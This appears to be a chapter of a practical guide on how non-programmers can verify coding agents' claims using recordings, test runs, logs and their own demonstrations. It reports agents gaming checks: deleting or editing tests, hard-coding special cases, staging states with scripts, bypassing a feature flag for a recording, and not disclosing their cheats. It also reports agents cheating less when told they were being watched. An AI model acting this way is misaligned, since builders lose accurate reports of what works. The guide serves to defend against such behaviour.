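Agreement between an agent's own materials may not support a claim. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a failed attempt in which three sources agreed, but their agreement added no independent evidence because all three came from that attempt. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), when one agentic system writes both the software and its tests, the two can share a misreading of the request. For example, if a builder asks for bookings to close "two days before" and means two working days, but the agent takes this to mean 48 hours, the code and the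 test will agree and both will be wrong.

A good result is also weaker evidence when the agent picked it from several tries. If a faulty form saves a message on 30% of tries, an agent that tries once and reports what happened has a 30% chance of showing a good result. An agent that tries five times and shows the best result has an 83% chance. The two pictures could be identical, so the builder needs to know how the agent obtained them to judge their value.

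### Reviewing evidence or seeing for oneself

Practitioners disagree about whether a builder should judge artifacts or just try the feature. Anthropic recommends evidence partly because reviewing it is faster than repeating the check. Willison is stricter: "I never trust any feature until I've seen it running with my own eye".

The two positions are closer than they sound. Willison says he built Showboat because of his rule. An agent uses it to prepare a demonstration for him to read, and he wants such tools to reduce the time people spend on manual checks, so he evidently accepts a recorded demonstration as at least part of seeing. Anthropic makes a claim about speed and about sessions nobody watched. It doesn't claim that people catch as many faults by reviewing evidence as by trying the software.

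Two groups have studied something close to this question, but with web-browsing agents instead of coding agents. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) gave 14 people eight answers from a web agent, half of them wrong, and asked them to accept or correct each one. For half of the tasks, participants saw the answer with links to its sources. For the rest, they used HANSEL, which finds the pages the answer depended on and opens them as interactive pages with the agent's searches and filters still in place. In both conditions, participants could also check a step-by-step record of the agent's actions.

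People checked answers faster with HANSEL, averaging 130 seconds on the ones they got right in the end, compared with 168 without it. With only the links, people often repeated the agent's work in their own browser. They finished without leaving the interface in 2 of 42 successful trials, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL. Accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, people ended with the right one in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without.

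Their confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale. Some participants accepted the agent's answer after checking only that it had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were correct. Zhang and colleagues see a risk here that people will trust the displayed evidence too much.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each. In the last one, they tested a new display that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster with the new display but were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been without it. In an earlier study, people who had accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

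Both studies support Anthropic's claim about speed, but they give no strong reason to think that well-presented evidence makes people better at catching mistakes. Both are also small, and neither compared looking at a static screenshot with trying the software. People could click on and search HANSEL's pages, so using them was closer to trying the software than looking at most artifacts is.

Willison's rule also has a limit, because the value of seeing a feature run depends on what the person checks. A builder who presses the button and sees the thank-you note appear can rule out an invented or selected picture. But if 60% of broken forms display the note, the builder could see it on a broken form too, so they also have to check that the message reached the messages table.

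Whether reading an artifact is faster than repeating the check depends on who is checking. An engineer may have to wait for a long series of tests to rerun, so reading the output is much quicker. A builder can send a message and check that it appears in a minute or two, but may need longer to understand a log. For small on-screen features, trying the feature is therefore often both the faster and the stricter check. Artifacts are indispensable when the builder can't easily try the feature, as with a task that runs overnight or a site that has to handle a hundred visitors at once.

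How much checking a claim needs also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to match the depth of checking to the decision it informs, and to concentrate on claims that determine what they accept, release or build on. A screenshot is enough to confirm the colour of a button. Before real customers rely on a payment page or login, the builder should test the live version personally, even if the agent has supplied good evidence that it works.

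## Screenshots, recordings and live demonstrations

Screenshots and recordings are the easiest evidence to ask for because a builder can understand them without reading code. But the agent chooses what to show, and it usually records a copy of the app running on its own machine. A genuine recording of a contact form may not show whether the form works for visitors, so the builder also needs to try it themselves.

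### How an agent uses and films an app

An agent operates an app by repeatedly taking a screenshot, working out what is on the screen, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot to see what changed. According to Pesok (2026), in *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale*, Cognition gave its coding agent, Devin, tools to take screenshots, move the mouse, click, drag, type, scroll, wait, zoom, and start or stop a recording. Devin uses them on a virtual machine, a simulated computer on a company's servers. Some agents also read the browser's internal description of the page, including one that Google's Kevin Hou described in a talk summarised by the conference AI Engineer. That agent uses the resulting images to improve its work, and the user gets the recording.

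An agent can also write a script that does the clicking. Willison's *Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video* (June 2026) introduces a command that plays such a script in a browser and records it. An agent wrote a script for Datasette, his tool for exploring databases. It pressed the buttons, typed three invented tasks into a form and waited for the words "3 rows inserted" before continuing. The same script can run unchanged on a later version of the software, which makes it easier to compare the two versions.

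Willison's film also shows how much preparation an honest demonstration can involve. At his request, the agent first created a demonstration database. The agent's script also replaced the browser's clipboard with a stand-in. The film therefore shows that the "Copied" message appears with the stand-in, but it isn't evidence that copying works in an ordinary browser.

The recording a builder receives has often been edited. Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings* describes how this works for the agents of Warp, a company that sells tools for programmers. While the agent works, the system logs when each successful interaction starts and ends. It then cuts the time between interactions, including waits for network replies. It adds ripples where the agent clicked, trails where the mouse moved, and labels for keys that leave no mark on the screen. It labels typed text only as "typing…"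 to avoid exposing anything private.

These cuts make a long session watchable, but they also hide delays, so a contact form that keeps visitors waiting for half a minute can look instant. Devin also adds captions such as "Feature confirmed working" to its recordings. These captions are the agent's claims, even though the recording underneath is real.

### What current products hand back

Google (2025) launched Antigravity, its platform for coding agents, with the advice "Verify with Artifacts, not logs". It reasoned that scrolling through an agent's raw actions is tedious, so the agent should produce task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings for people to review. This use of "artifact" is broad enough to include a task list with every item ticked, which is easy to read but is still the agent's own account of its work.

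Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, followed in February 2026 with *Cloud Agents with Computer Use*. The table compares these two products with Devin and Replit's App Testing, as their documentation described them in the second half of 2026. The sources are Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, Cursor's *Capabilities*, Cognition's *Testing and recordings* and Replit's *App Testing*.

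| Product | When the agent tries the app | What the builder gets | How the builder can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity IDE | After coding, it may open a browser | A written walkthrough, which may include a screenshot or recording | Comment on the picture or film, and the agent revises the app |
| Cursor cloud agents | During the work, or on request | Videos, screenshots and references to logs | Take control of the agent's desktop, then hand it back |
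| Devin | After proposing a code change, if the user agrees, or on request | A test report with labelled screenshots, and a video with chapters | Correct the test plan before the agent runs it |
| Replit App Testing | When the agent decides enough has changed | A summary and a video replay divided into sections | Take over the browser when the agent gets stuck, for example at a login |

None of these products guarantees a recording of every feature. Replit's agent doesn't test after every message, and App Testing is off in Free Mode. In *Cursor iOS doesn’t create demo videos*, ZoellaB asked why a finished job had no video. A Cursor employee replied that cloud agents don't always record one but do so more reliably when asked, and suggested putting a standing request for videos in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions the agent reads before it starts work.

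Replit introduced App Testing in September 2025, with *Agent 3 Launch*. The agent enters mock data when needed, so a replay can show features working on invented records. If the agent reaches a login it can't pass, it asks the builder to take over. If it gets no answer within ten minutes, it continues without help, and the test may end there. A builder who was away could return to find that the agent never got past the login page.

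In May 2026, Google split Antigravity into separate products. The main one now has a command, "/browser", for sending an agent to a web page, as Irani (2026) shows in *Getting Started with Antigravity 2.0*. A user with a business account complained in *Google Antigravity Subagent Browser* that the new version hid the agent's browser and had no setting to show it again. This is one person's report, but anyone who couldn't see the browser would have to rely on what the agent chose to capture.

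A recording can differ from the delivered app. In Cursor's launch post, *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, Nelle and Robbins describe an agent that added links to a page of add-ons and recorded itself clicking each one. The page was behind a feature flag, a switch that hides unfinished features, which the agent bypassed for the recording and restored before uploading its work. This was harmless here, but an agent that bypasses a login in the same way can record a working members' page that no member can reach.

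Taking control of the agent's desktop avoids some of this, because the builder decides what to click. Cursor also no longer requires users to connect a code-hosting account before starting a cloud agent, which makes this option easier for people who don't program. But the desktop still runs the agent's copy of the app, with whatever data and settings the agent gave it.

### What Cognition learned from testing with Devin

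Pesok's account is the most detailed of these because it covers what went wrong. Early versions of Devin often tested unrelated parts of the product, got stuck during setup, or missed the behaviour that the change was meant to affect.

Cognition now requires Devin to write a test plan first and base it on the code. Otherwise, Pesok writes, models tend to assume routes through the app that don't exist. Reading the code also shows Devin what has to be in place before a feature appears, such as several running services, an administrator's setting or a feature flag. According to Cognition's documentation, users should expect a short plan built around the one sequence of steps that best proves the feature works. Devin sends the plan before starting so the user can correct it.

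A plan based on the code can still repeat the agent's misreading of the request, just as the agent's own tests can. Only the builder knows what they meant and can check the plan against it. For a form that is supposed to save messages, "Press Send and check for the thank-you note" is a poor plan because it doesn't check whether the message was saved. Changing the plan is much easier than arguing about the recording.

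While testing, Devin marks the start of each test on the recording's timeline and notes whether each check passed, failed or was untested. Pesok reports that Devin "will lie less about its findings" if it writes down what it expects immediately before each action. He compares this to writing a test before the code it will check, and argues that a prediction makes it harder to explain away an unexpected result.

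Before pressing Send on the contact form, Devin might write that the message should appear at the top of the owner's list. If the list stays empty, the check has failed. Without the prediction, Devin could see the thank-you note and decide that was the result it expected.

Pesok gives no figures for this effect, describes no comparison between runs with and without predictions, and works on the product he is describing. His finding is therefore an engineer's observation, though a plausible one, and the builder can act on it by writing a single sentence. The prediction is useful even if it doesn't make the agent more honest, because the builder can compare it with what happens on the screen.

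Some of Cognition's improvements also mean that a recording shows less. Signing in through screenshots is slow and expensive, so Devin saved the steps as a script that does it in seconds. A recording that starts with the user already signed in is not evidence that the login page works.

Pesok lists two faults that Cognition hadn't solved. The first concerns toasts, which are messages that appear only briefly. If Devin takes its screenshot a moment too early or too late, the toast isn't in it, and the model can become confused about whether it appeared. A thank-you note missing from a screenshot is therefore weak evidence of a fault. It's better to ask for a recording, or to check something that lasts, such as the message in the owner's list.

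The second fault is that models sometimes run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, to put the app into a certain state instead of clicking through it. Pesok calls this cheating, though he accepts that it can help to test how something functions. An agent could make the thank-you note appear this way even if the Send button does nothing. If a note appears in one of Warp's films without a click mark, the builder should ask what triggered it, although the editing may have cut the click.

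The number of these tests that Cognition's customers approved each day more than doubled in the couple of months before Pesok's post. This suggests that customers want the tests, but it doesn't show how often Devin's verdicts were right.

### When the recording doesn't arrive

Users of Cursor's cloud agents have reported several ways for a recording to fail. In *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR*, users described agents that saved screenshots and videos that never appeared in the pull request. An employee explained that Cursor didn't yet support posting them there. Cursor has since added a setting for this, which users have to turn on. Another user's agents announced a finished recording when there was nothing to watch, and the user listed four patterns: no recording at all, a raw tag instead of the video, a broken link, and a bare file name.

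In *Getting Video Demos out of Cloud Agents*, Mikil_Foss reported that agents usually attached broken video files they had made with a browser script, and often said they had no recording tools. A Cursor employee called this a known class of bug. In *Cannot Use Agent Demos with Prior Environments*, an employee wrote that recording worked only with recent Claude models, and a user replied that an agent running another model had installed its own recording tool. In *Agent Demos not showing inline*, the video existed, but the user couldn't see it in the usual place because the step that adds the labels had failed.

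People write to a support forum when something has gone wrong, so these threads don't show how often recordings fail. But the failures described there make a missing recording weaker evidence that a feature is broken. In the earlier example of 300 features, a missing screenshot raised the chance of a fault from 33% to 80%. If a faulty recorder also loses a third of the recordings that would otherwise exist, for broken and working features alike, then 60 broken features and about 73 working ones have no recording, and a missing recording raises the chance of a fault only to 45%.

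Knowing why a recording failed can restore some of that information. Cognition lists app crashes during the test and video processing that takes too long among the common causes. Warp stops any recording at ten minutes or one gibibyte, and discards it if the user cancels the conversation. A builder can ask for the exact error and one more attempt. If that fails too, it is usually quicker to open the app.

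### Asking for a recording

Cognition's documentation gives "Test everything" and "Make sure the app works" as examples of vague instructions. Its better examples name a sequence of steps and a visible result, such as adding an item to a cart, completing the checkout and confirming that the total is right. One of Warp's example requests asks for two conditions in the same film, first with a new setting off and then with it on. For the contact form, a builder could write:

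> Open the contact page at its published address and record the screen for the whole test. Before each action, write down what you expect to see. Use the mouse and keyboard as a visitor would, and don't run scripts in the page. Send a message from "Orla Finch 417". Then open the page where I read messages, reload it, and show that message there. Next, try to send the form with the email box empty. Mark each step as passed, failed or not tested. Tell me about any sample data, stand-ins, changed settings or earlier failed attempts. If you can't record the screen, say so and give me the error.

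The made-up name shows that the recording isn't left over from earlier work. But the agent knew the name before starting and could have placed it on the page, so it isn't a fully fresh input. The request for earlier attempts is meant to stop the agent from showing only the one that worked, and the published address reduces the risk that the recording shows another copy. The agent could still disregard any of these instructions, so the builder should check the recording for the address, the name and the clicks.

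The builder should also check that a still picture shows the actual app. Hou's talk covered using Antigravity to create images of a design before anyone writes the website, and such a mock-up can look like a screenshot of a finished page. Opening the page and comparing it with the picture takes a few seconds.

When an agent is fixing a bug, the builder can ask for a recording of the bug before the fix and another recording afterwards. Warp has an agent reproduce reported bugs before it reviews proposed fixes. Warp considers this one of the best uses of recording, because a recording either shows the bug or doesn't. A single recording can prove that a failure is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that a feature works. If the "before" recording doesn't show the bug, the agent may be testing the wrong thing, and the "after" recording is little evidence that the fix worked.

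### Features that only look finished

Replit's engineers use the term "Potemkin interfaces" for features that look functional but aren't, such as a contact form that thanks the visitor but discards the message, or a sales chart drawn from fixed numbers. Peter Zhong, Jacky Zhao and Ryan Carelli of Replit discuss the problem in *Enabling Agent 3 to Self-Test at Scale with REPL-Based Verification*, a post that Plushcap summarises.

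Such features are common in newly generated apps. According to ZenML, a company that keeps a database of accounts of AI systems in use, Replit found in internal evaluations that more than 30% of features were broken when the agent first generated them. If each feature independently had a 30% chance of being broken, an app with five features would have a 17% chance (0.7 to the fifth power) of having none broken, and an app with ten would have a 3% chance.

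That 30% is close to the one-third used in the calculation about missing recordings, but it describes features before the agent tested and repaired them, so a builder who receives an app afterwards might find fewer faults. The figure is also a company's report on its own product, and it covers all broken features, not only those that looked finished.

ZenML describes several kinds of check that Replit tried before it settled on testing in a browser. A tool that scans the code for errors can miss a Potemkin interface, because a button connected to nothing may contain no error. A test of a working server can also pass even if the button never sends it a request. A browser test can catch both faults because it presses the button. Replit's version combines ordinary browser automation with code that the agent writes and runs as it goes.

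Replit also found that users without technical skills couldn't spot these faults by reading the code and thought manual testing was tedious. That is a good argument for letting the agent test first, and a reason to keep the builder's own demonstration short and choose steps that a Potemkin interface would probably fail.

### The demonstration the builder runs

The demonstration should use the published address, opened outside the platform where the agent works. Before starting, the builder can save time by asking the agent, "Which parts of this feature still use sample data, and which buttons don't do anything yet? What should a visitor see if they leave the email box empty?" The builder should also write down what they expect from each step, because a person can convince themselves that a failed step passed, just as an agent can. They should enter only made-up data, which they will need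 to delete afterwards on a platform such as Lovable, where the preview and the published app share data.

The first step is to enter a fresh input, such as an oddly worded message or, for a calculation, awkward numbers. Seven items at 3.35 each should cost 23.45, a total that is unlikely to appear in sample data. Fresh input exposes invented and staged results, including features that work only on the examples the agent was given. It doesn't expose a page that only repeats what the visitor typed, since a new message can appear in a list without being sent or saved.

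Reloading the page tests for that. A browser can hold new entries in temporary memory, and reloading clears this memory and fetches the page again. If the message disappears, the feature changed only what was on the screen. If it stays, the builder still can't be sure that it reached the database, because a web page can also store a message in the browser, where it survives a reload but the owner would never see it.

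The next step is to open the app on another device, preferably a phone using mobile data instead of the home network, and look for the same message, signing in to the same account if the page requires one. A message saved only in the first browser won't appear on the second device. This step also exposes one kind of misplaced evidence, an app that runs only on the builder's own computer. In Irani's tutorial, for example, the agent starts the finished website on his own machine. An address that begins with "localhost" or "127.0.0.1" always refers to the device that opens it, so it won't open that website on the phone. If the builder opens the preview's address on both devices, this check won't reveal a mix-up between the preview and the live version.

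An app that shows everybody's data to everybody could still pass every step so far. To check for this, the builder creates a second account with a different email address and signs in with it on the second device. Messages, orders and files from the first account shouldn't appear in the second account's lists or search results. The builder should also copy the address of a page that shows one of the first user's records and open it from the second account, then again without signing in. If the record appears either time, the app has a serious fault.

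This step exposes evidence that is too narrow, since a demonstration with one user can't show whether the app keeps users apart. A failure is much more informative than a pass, because the screen may hide other people's records while the server still sends them to anyone with some technical skill who requests them directly. A pass therefore isn't enough to show that an app's private information is safe.

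The last step is to enter something wrong. The builder can leave the email box empty, type letters into a phone number, book a date in the past, or press Send twice quickly. The app should refuse the bad entries with a message visitors can understand, and the double press should create only one record. The builder can also try valid entries such as the surname O'Brien or a very long message, which sometimes break a form that works with short, simple text. Agents' recordings often show only one successful route, and wrong entries can show that this covered too little. They can also reveal a form that reports success whatever happens. They don't show whether the server would refuse the same entry sent another way, because the rule may exist only on the page.

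A similar check is to load the form, put the phone in flight mode and press Send. If the page still thanks the visitor, the thank-you note doesn't depend on the server receiving anything. This may be harmless, since some apps deliberately hold messages and send them once the connection returns. To find out, the builder can reconnect, wait a minute and see whether the message arrives.

These steps will still miss some faults. They don't show whether an alert email went out, and they can easily miss faults that come and go. A form that saves two messages out of five has a 40% chance of passing a single try, but only about a 6% chance of passing three in a row. Sending a new message at each step, instead of looking for the first one every time, makes the demonstration stricter for almost no extra work.

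## Test runs and logs

A builder can try a contact form by hand in a few minutes, but few people will repeat every step each time the agent changes something. Automated tests can repeat the steps in seconds, and the agent can paste the results into its report. How strong this evidence is depends on what the tests check, and the agent often wrote those tests.

### How to read a test run

A test for the contact form might send a message without an email address and check that the server refuses it. A test run carries out a whole set of tests and ends with a count. Tools differ in layout, but most print something close to these four lines:

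```
Tests run: 12
Passed:     9
Failed:     1
Skipped:    2
```

Nine tests produced the expected result. One didn't, so either the form or the test is wrong. The tool skipped two others, so they provide no evidence either way. The total here includes skipped tests, but some tools leave them out. The "Tests run" and "Skipped" lines matter as much as "Failed". If last week's run had 15 tests and this one has 12, the builder should ask why three are missing.

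When a command ends, it also returns an exit code, a number for other programs to read. Zero means the command reported no failure, and any other number means something went wrong. The run above would normally return 1. If the agent marked the failing test to be skipped, the run would normally return 0. A program that checks only exit codes would then display a green tick, even though three of the 12 tests never ran.

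A log is the text a program writes as it runs, usually with the time at the start of each line. After a visitor presses Send on the contact form, the server might write "14:02:07 message saved". The agent chose the wording and when the program prints it. If the program prints the line before trying to save, the line appears even when saving fails. A success line in the app's own log is therefore close to a claim by the agent. An error line is often better evidence, because many errors come from the database or another component the agent didn't write.

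The builder can check the log by noting the time, sending a new input and reading every line from that minute. Many hosting services have a page that shows the log, so the agent doesn't need to copy it out. The builder can ask about any line containing words such as "error", "failed", "denied" or "timeout". If the log has no lines for that minute, the input may never have reached the server, or the log may belong to the other copy of the app.

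### Commands that report success without doing the work

A command can exit with code 0 without having done anything. Many commands prompt for an answer before they act, such as whether to delete the listed files. The software that runs an agent's commands often closes standard input, so the command receives no answer. It then uses its default, which may be to do nothing, and exits normally.

*RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 156 ways of calling such commands with the channel closed. In 18 (11.5%), the command returned 0 without doing what it was supposed to do. For example, a command for clearing out unused data removed nothing, and a deletion command left the files in place. In 12 others, the command acted without the confirmation it normally asks for. In the paper's opening example, a script deleted a database and returned 0, and the agent reported that the rows were still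 there.

The 11.5% applies only to commands that ask questions, which the researchers chose for that reason. But seven of the eight agent programs they examined, including Claude Code and Codex, close the channel when no terminal is attached. In *RECEIPT*, false claims of success fell from 34 to 9 across five models when agents had a tool that reported what each command was waiting for. Some false reports therefore come from limits on what the agent could see, and a different model might have made the same mistake.

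Piping a command's output through a filter can also hide a failure, because the exit code may be the filter's. The same researchers replayed commands from public agent sessions and found six that printed a failure but still returned 0 for this reason. The builder's best protection is to ask for evidence of the effect as well as the exit code. For example, the agent can list what remains after a deletion, or list the tables after creating one.

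Sometimes no tests run. In one of Gao's repair experiments, an agent's edit broke a part of Django that the testing tool also used, so neither of the two requested sets of tests could start. The tests neither passed nor failed, but the agent claimed a fix. Gao also examined a helper script from Superpowers, the collection that contains Vincent's rule about evidence. When npm, the program that starts the tests, was missing, the script could end with "all tests clean" although it had run none. Gao set up this case on purpose, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. A builder can rule out the problem by checking that the "Tests run" number is above zero.

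### Why a passing run may prove little

Even when tests run, they may check too little. In one session from Yang and colleagues' study of work reports, a user wanted new, rebuilt and recovered database tables to have the same indexes, which are lookup lists that help the database find rows quickly. Two tests that compared indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But the code stopped before restoring the indexes whenever a table already had a composite key (an identifier made from several columns), and the tests hadn't covered that case. A booking app's tests would have the same gap if they booked a free slot but never tried one that was already taken.

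A large number of tests does not guarantee thorough testing. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 software projects and had three coding agents write new ones. On average, the agents' tests covered more of the code and caught more planted faults than the originals. The advantage shrank on larger projects, and much of it came from the number of tests. Claude Code wrote about seven times as many tests as the human developers, but each covered only 2.2 lines of code on average, compared with 8.5 for a human-written test. At those rates, 200 tests from Claude Code cover about as much code as 52 written by people.

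The researchers also replaced the contents of every function with code that does nothing and ran the tests again. Some tests still passed, so they weren't checking what the functions did. On average, Claude Code had the highest share of these tests. The share was also lowest for Python, higher for C++ and highest for Rust, so it could be different for a typical web app.

A test can also be wrong in the same way as the code. Suppose the contact form mistakenly cuts messages off after 200 characters. An agent that writes its test from what the form does may record the shortened message as the expected result, and the test will pass as long as the fault remains. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests. In 75 of them (11.1%), it kept tests whose expected result was wrong or weakened, and some of these tests preserved behaviour that the agent had recognised as a mistake.

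An agent can also change existing tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file". *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists subtler changes, such as loosening a comparison, rewriting the expected output, or adding a mark that makes the tool skip a test. In the four-line count, deleting a test lowers the total and skipping one raises "Skipped", but loosening a comparison leaves both unchanged and turns a failure into a pass.

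Another common weakness is the use of mocks, which imitate real services during a test. Mocks can be useful, for example to keep a test from sending real emails or charging a card. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, searched more than 1.2 million commits from 2025. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The researchers didn't judge whether each mock was appropriate, but they warn that tests with mocks may be easier to generate and worse at checking real interactions.

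The OpenCode add-on passed a test that used a mock client instead of OpenCode itself, and then hung. Gao found a more extreme version of this problem in a search of 2,283 attempts to repair software. In five confirmed cases, an agent wrote a script that checked a simulation of the program. Each script passed with the agent's repair, the official repair and the original broken code. At least two of the agents submitted their work after the simulation succeeded.

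For the contact form, the builder can ask, "Which of these tests use the real database and the real email service, and which use stand-ins?" A test with a stand-in email service can show that the app tried to send an alert, but not that the real service accepted it.

Finally, a passing test run may come from another version of the code, as the health check of the old production system did. An agent might run the tests at 14:10, make one more edit at 14:25 and report the earlier result. The transcript shows the order of these steps, so the builder can ask for a run after the last edit and the ID of the commit it tested.

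### When the agent fits the code to the test

An agent that can't pass a test honestly may cheat. Zhong and colleagues measured this by altering the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written request. In one task, a correct program would find two matching numbers, but the altered test required three. They told the agents to follow the request and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had disobeyed.

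In results published in October 2025, when one expected result was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks drawn from real software projects but only 2.9% of those based on short puzzles. Some agents edited the tests. Others added a special case to the program that returned the wrong answer the test expected for its exact input and left all other answers unchanged. These rates don't measure how often an ordinary pass is dishonest, because the tasks had no honest solution. They are more relevant when a test conflicts with the request or the agent can't repair the fault.

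Newer models still cheat. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, November 2026) ran the short puzzles with three Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 2.8%, and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. The smallest model cheated least, so more capable models aren't necessarily more honest. Every cheat was a special case in the program, and none left an edited test behind.

Some agents still cheat by editing tests. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that on *ImpossibleBench*, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.8 modified tests rose from 21% to 68% when it had a memory of earlier, harmless sessions. So if an agent keeps notes from one session to the next, its good behaviour early in a project may not continue.

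Ghosh added one sentence to Sonnet 5.5's instructions and repeated 60 of the tasks. The number of cheats fell from 22 to 8 when the sentence was a notice that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, to 6 when it was "This session is recorded," and to 1 when it was a plain instruction not to write special cases for the tests. The model did just as well as before on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

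In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, wording had a smaller effect on larger projects. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of one set of project tasks with loose instructions and 54% with strict ones. Letting the agent stop and ask for a person when it thought the task was faulty cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

It also helps to ask the agent what it did. After the 55 cheats in Ghosh's main comparison, he asked each agent for a final report on "what you changed, why, and anything they should know". All 55 reports disclosed the special case. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 cheats. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found less candour in a similar experiment with other models, where only 72 of 264 cheating episodes (27%) included a clear explanation of the conflict. The paper points out that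 "all tests pass" is true in a narrow sense even when the agent cheated to make them pass.

A builder should therefore ask a separate question after every run, such as "Does any code treat a test's input differently from other inputs?" A "yes" is useful, but a "no" is only the agent's claim, and running the code on a few new inputs of the builder's own is a better check.

### Making a pass mean more

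Builders can get stronger evidence from tests with five steps, most of which need no knowledge of code.

The easiest approach is to have the agent list every test with its result, naming each one in a plain sentence. The list for a contact form might include "saves a message sent from the contact page", "refuses a message without an email address" and "sends the owner one alert for each message". Comparing the list with the request exposes missing conditions, such as very long messages. A name doesn't prove that the test checks what it describes, but a condition missing from the list probably wasn't tested.

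A detailed request gives the agent more to test. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote tests from descriptions of programs. Tests by Sol, an OpenAI model, caught 25.5% of the planted faults when the description was detailed. When Sol had only the developers' own documentation, which is often brief and incomplete, it wrote 40% fewer tests, and they caught 4.0% of the faults.

The next step is fail-first testing, which suits bug fixes especially well. The agent writes a test that reproduces the bug, runs it to confirm that it fails, then fixes the bug and runs the same test again. Willison asks his agents for "red/green TDD" (test-driven development), a short name for this method that current models understand. Red and green are the usual colours for failing and passing tests. Seeing the test fail at least rules out one that passes whatever happens, like the five simulations Gao found.

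A test meant to show a bug has to fail because of that bug. If it fails because of a misspelt file name, it can pass once the agent corrects the spelling, even though the bug remains. Anthropic's course page therefore tells users to confirm that the test fails for the reason they expect, and to commit it before asking for the repair. A builder can partly check the reason by reproducing the bug in the app and comparing what happens with the failure message, which usually gives an expected and an actual result.

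Anthropic's claim that such a test is "proof the bug is gone" if the agent couldn't rewrite it is too strong. In Gao's flush example, the check failed on the original code and passed on a repair that still didn't work. A repair can also break something else. In another of Gao's cases, two models made the same change to the testing tool pytest. The change passed both requested checks but failed the project's wider set of tests. So the second run should include every test in the project.

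The third step is to keep the agent from editing the tests during the repair. Anthropic suggests a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a set point and can block such edits. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but didn't prevent special cases. A lock would have stopped none of Ghosh's 55 cheats, because they were special cases too. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the agents also did worse on honest tasks. The builder's own fresh inputs are a kind of hidden test without that drawback, since the agent can still see the other tests.

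A builder can check for edited tests without setting up a lock. Code-hosting services list the files changed in each commit, and Hora and Robbes identified test files mostly by looking for "test" or "spec" in their names. If such a file appears in a commit that should only fix a bug, the builder can ask what changed in it, or follow Anthropic's alternative and reject the change.

These steps fit into one request:

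> Before you change anything else, write a test that fails because of this bug and give it a name I can understand. Run it, show me the full output and commit the test. Then fix the bug without editing, skipping or deleting any test, and don't write code that recognises a test's particular input. Run every test in the project and show me the full output and the commit identifier. If you think a test is wrong, or you can't make them all pass, stop and tell me.

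The fourth step is to run the tests outside the agent's workspace. A continuous integration (CI) service runs them on its own machines from a clean copy of the code. This exposes software that works only because of a file or setting in the agent's workspace, and it can also expose differences between machines. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent reported uploading a fix for a check that was failing on Windows. After further attempts, the user wrote that it was "still failing in CI" and offered to move the session to a Windows computer.

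The agent or a helper usually has to connect the project to the service. The builder should then open the service's page directly instead of relying on the agent's screenshot. There, the builder should find the run for the newest commit, press the button to rerun it, and read the four numbers as well as the tick. If the same commit passes once and then fails, either a test is unreliable or the feature has an intermittent fault.

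The hosted run also has weak points. The agent probably wrote the file that tells the service which tests to run, so that file, which is in the ".github/workflows" folder on GitHub, also belongs on the list of changes to watch. The service may lack the password for the email provider or the database, in which case tests that need either one may use stand-ins or not run at all. It also runs the same tests as the agent did, so a test that checks nothing meaningful can pass there too.

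The last step is to break the feature on purpose and see whether the tests fail, as Pasternak and colleagues did on a larger scale when they emptied the functions. The builder asks the agent to commit the working version and then, only in the preview, to switch off the part that saves messages, leaving the tests unchanged. The builder sends a message from the preview to check that it no longer arrives. If it still arrives, the agent may have broken something else or nothing. Once the builder has confirmed that the message doesn't arrive, the agent runs all the tests and shows the output.

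At least one test should fail, and its name should relate to saving messages. If all 12 still pass, none of them checks whether the form saves anything, even if their names suggest otherwise. The agent then restores the earlier commit and runs the tests again, and the builder sends one more message to check that the form works.

Tests that fail when a whole feature is switched off may still miss a smaller fault. In one analysis in *TestSuiteBench*, the agents' tests caught only about 38% of the planted faults. The exercise is therefore worth repeating with a specific mistake that would lose money or trust, such as a discount that applies twice or a booking page that accepts a slot that is already taken.

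| Step | What the builder can do alone | What takes the agent or a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Plain test names | Compare the list with the request | Check that each test matches its name |
| Fail-first test | Reproduce the bug by hand, then read both outputs | Write and run the test |
| Locked test files | Look for test files among the changes | Set up the lock |
| Hosted re-run | Start the run, compare the commit and read the counts | Connect the project to the service |
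| Breaking the feature | Confirm the break in the preview and read the output | Break and restore the code |

Builders who have time for only one of these checks on an important feature should probably choose the deliberate break. It shows whether the tests fail when the feature is broken, and the builder can confirm the break in the app.

### Showboat and the agent's record of its commands

All of these steps rely on unaltered tool output. Showboat, Willison's recording tool, is meant to provide this in a readable form. Willison explains that the agent builds a document piece by piece, using one command to add a note, another to add a picture, and a third, "exec", to run any command and record both the command and its output in the document.

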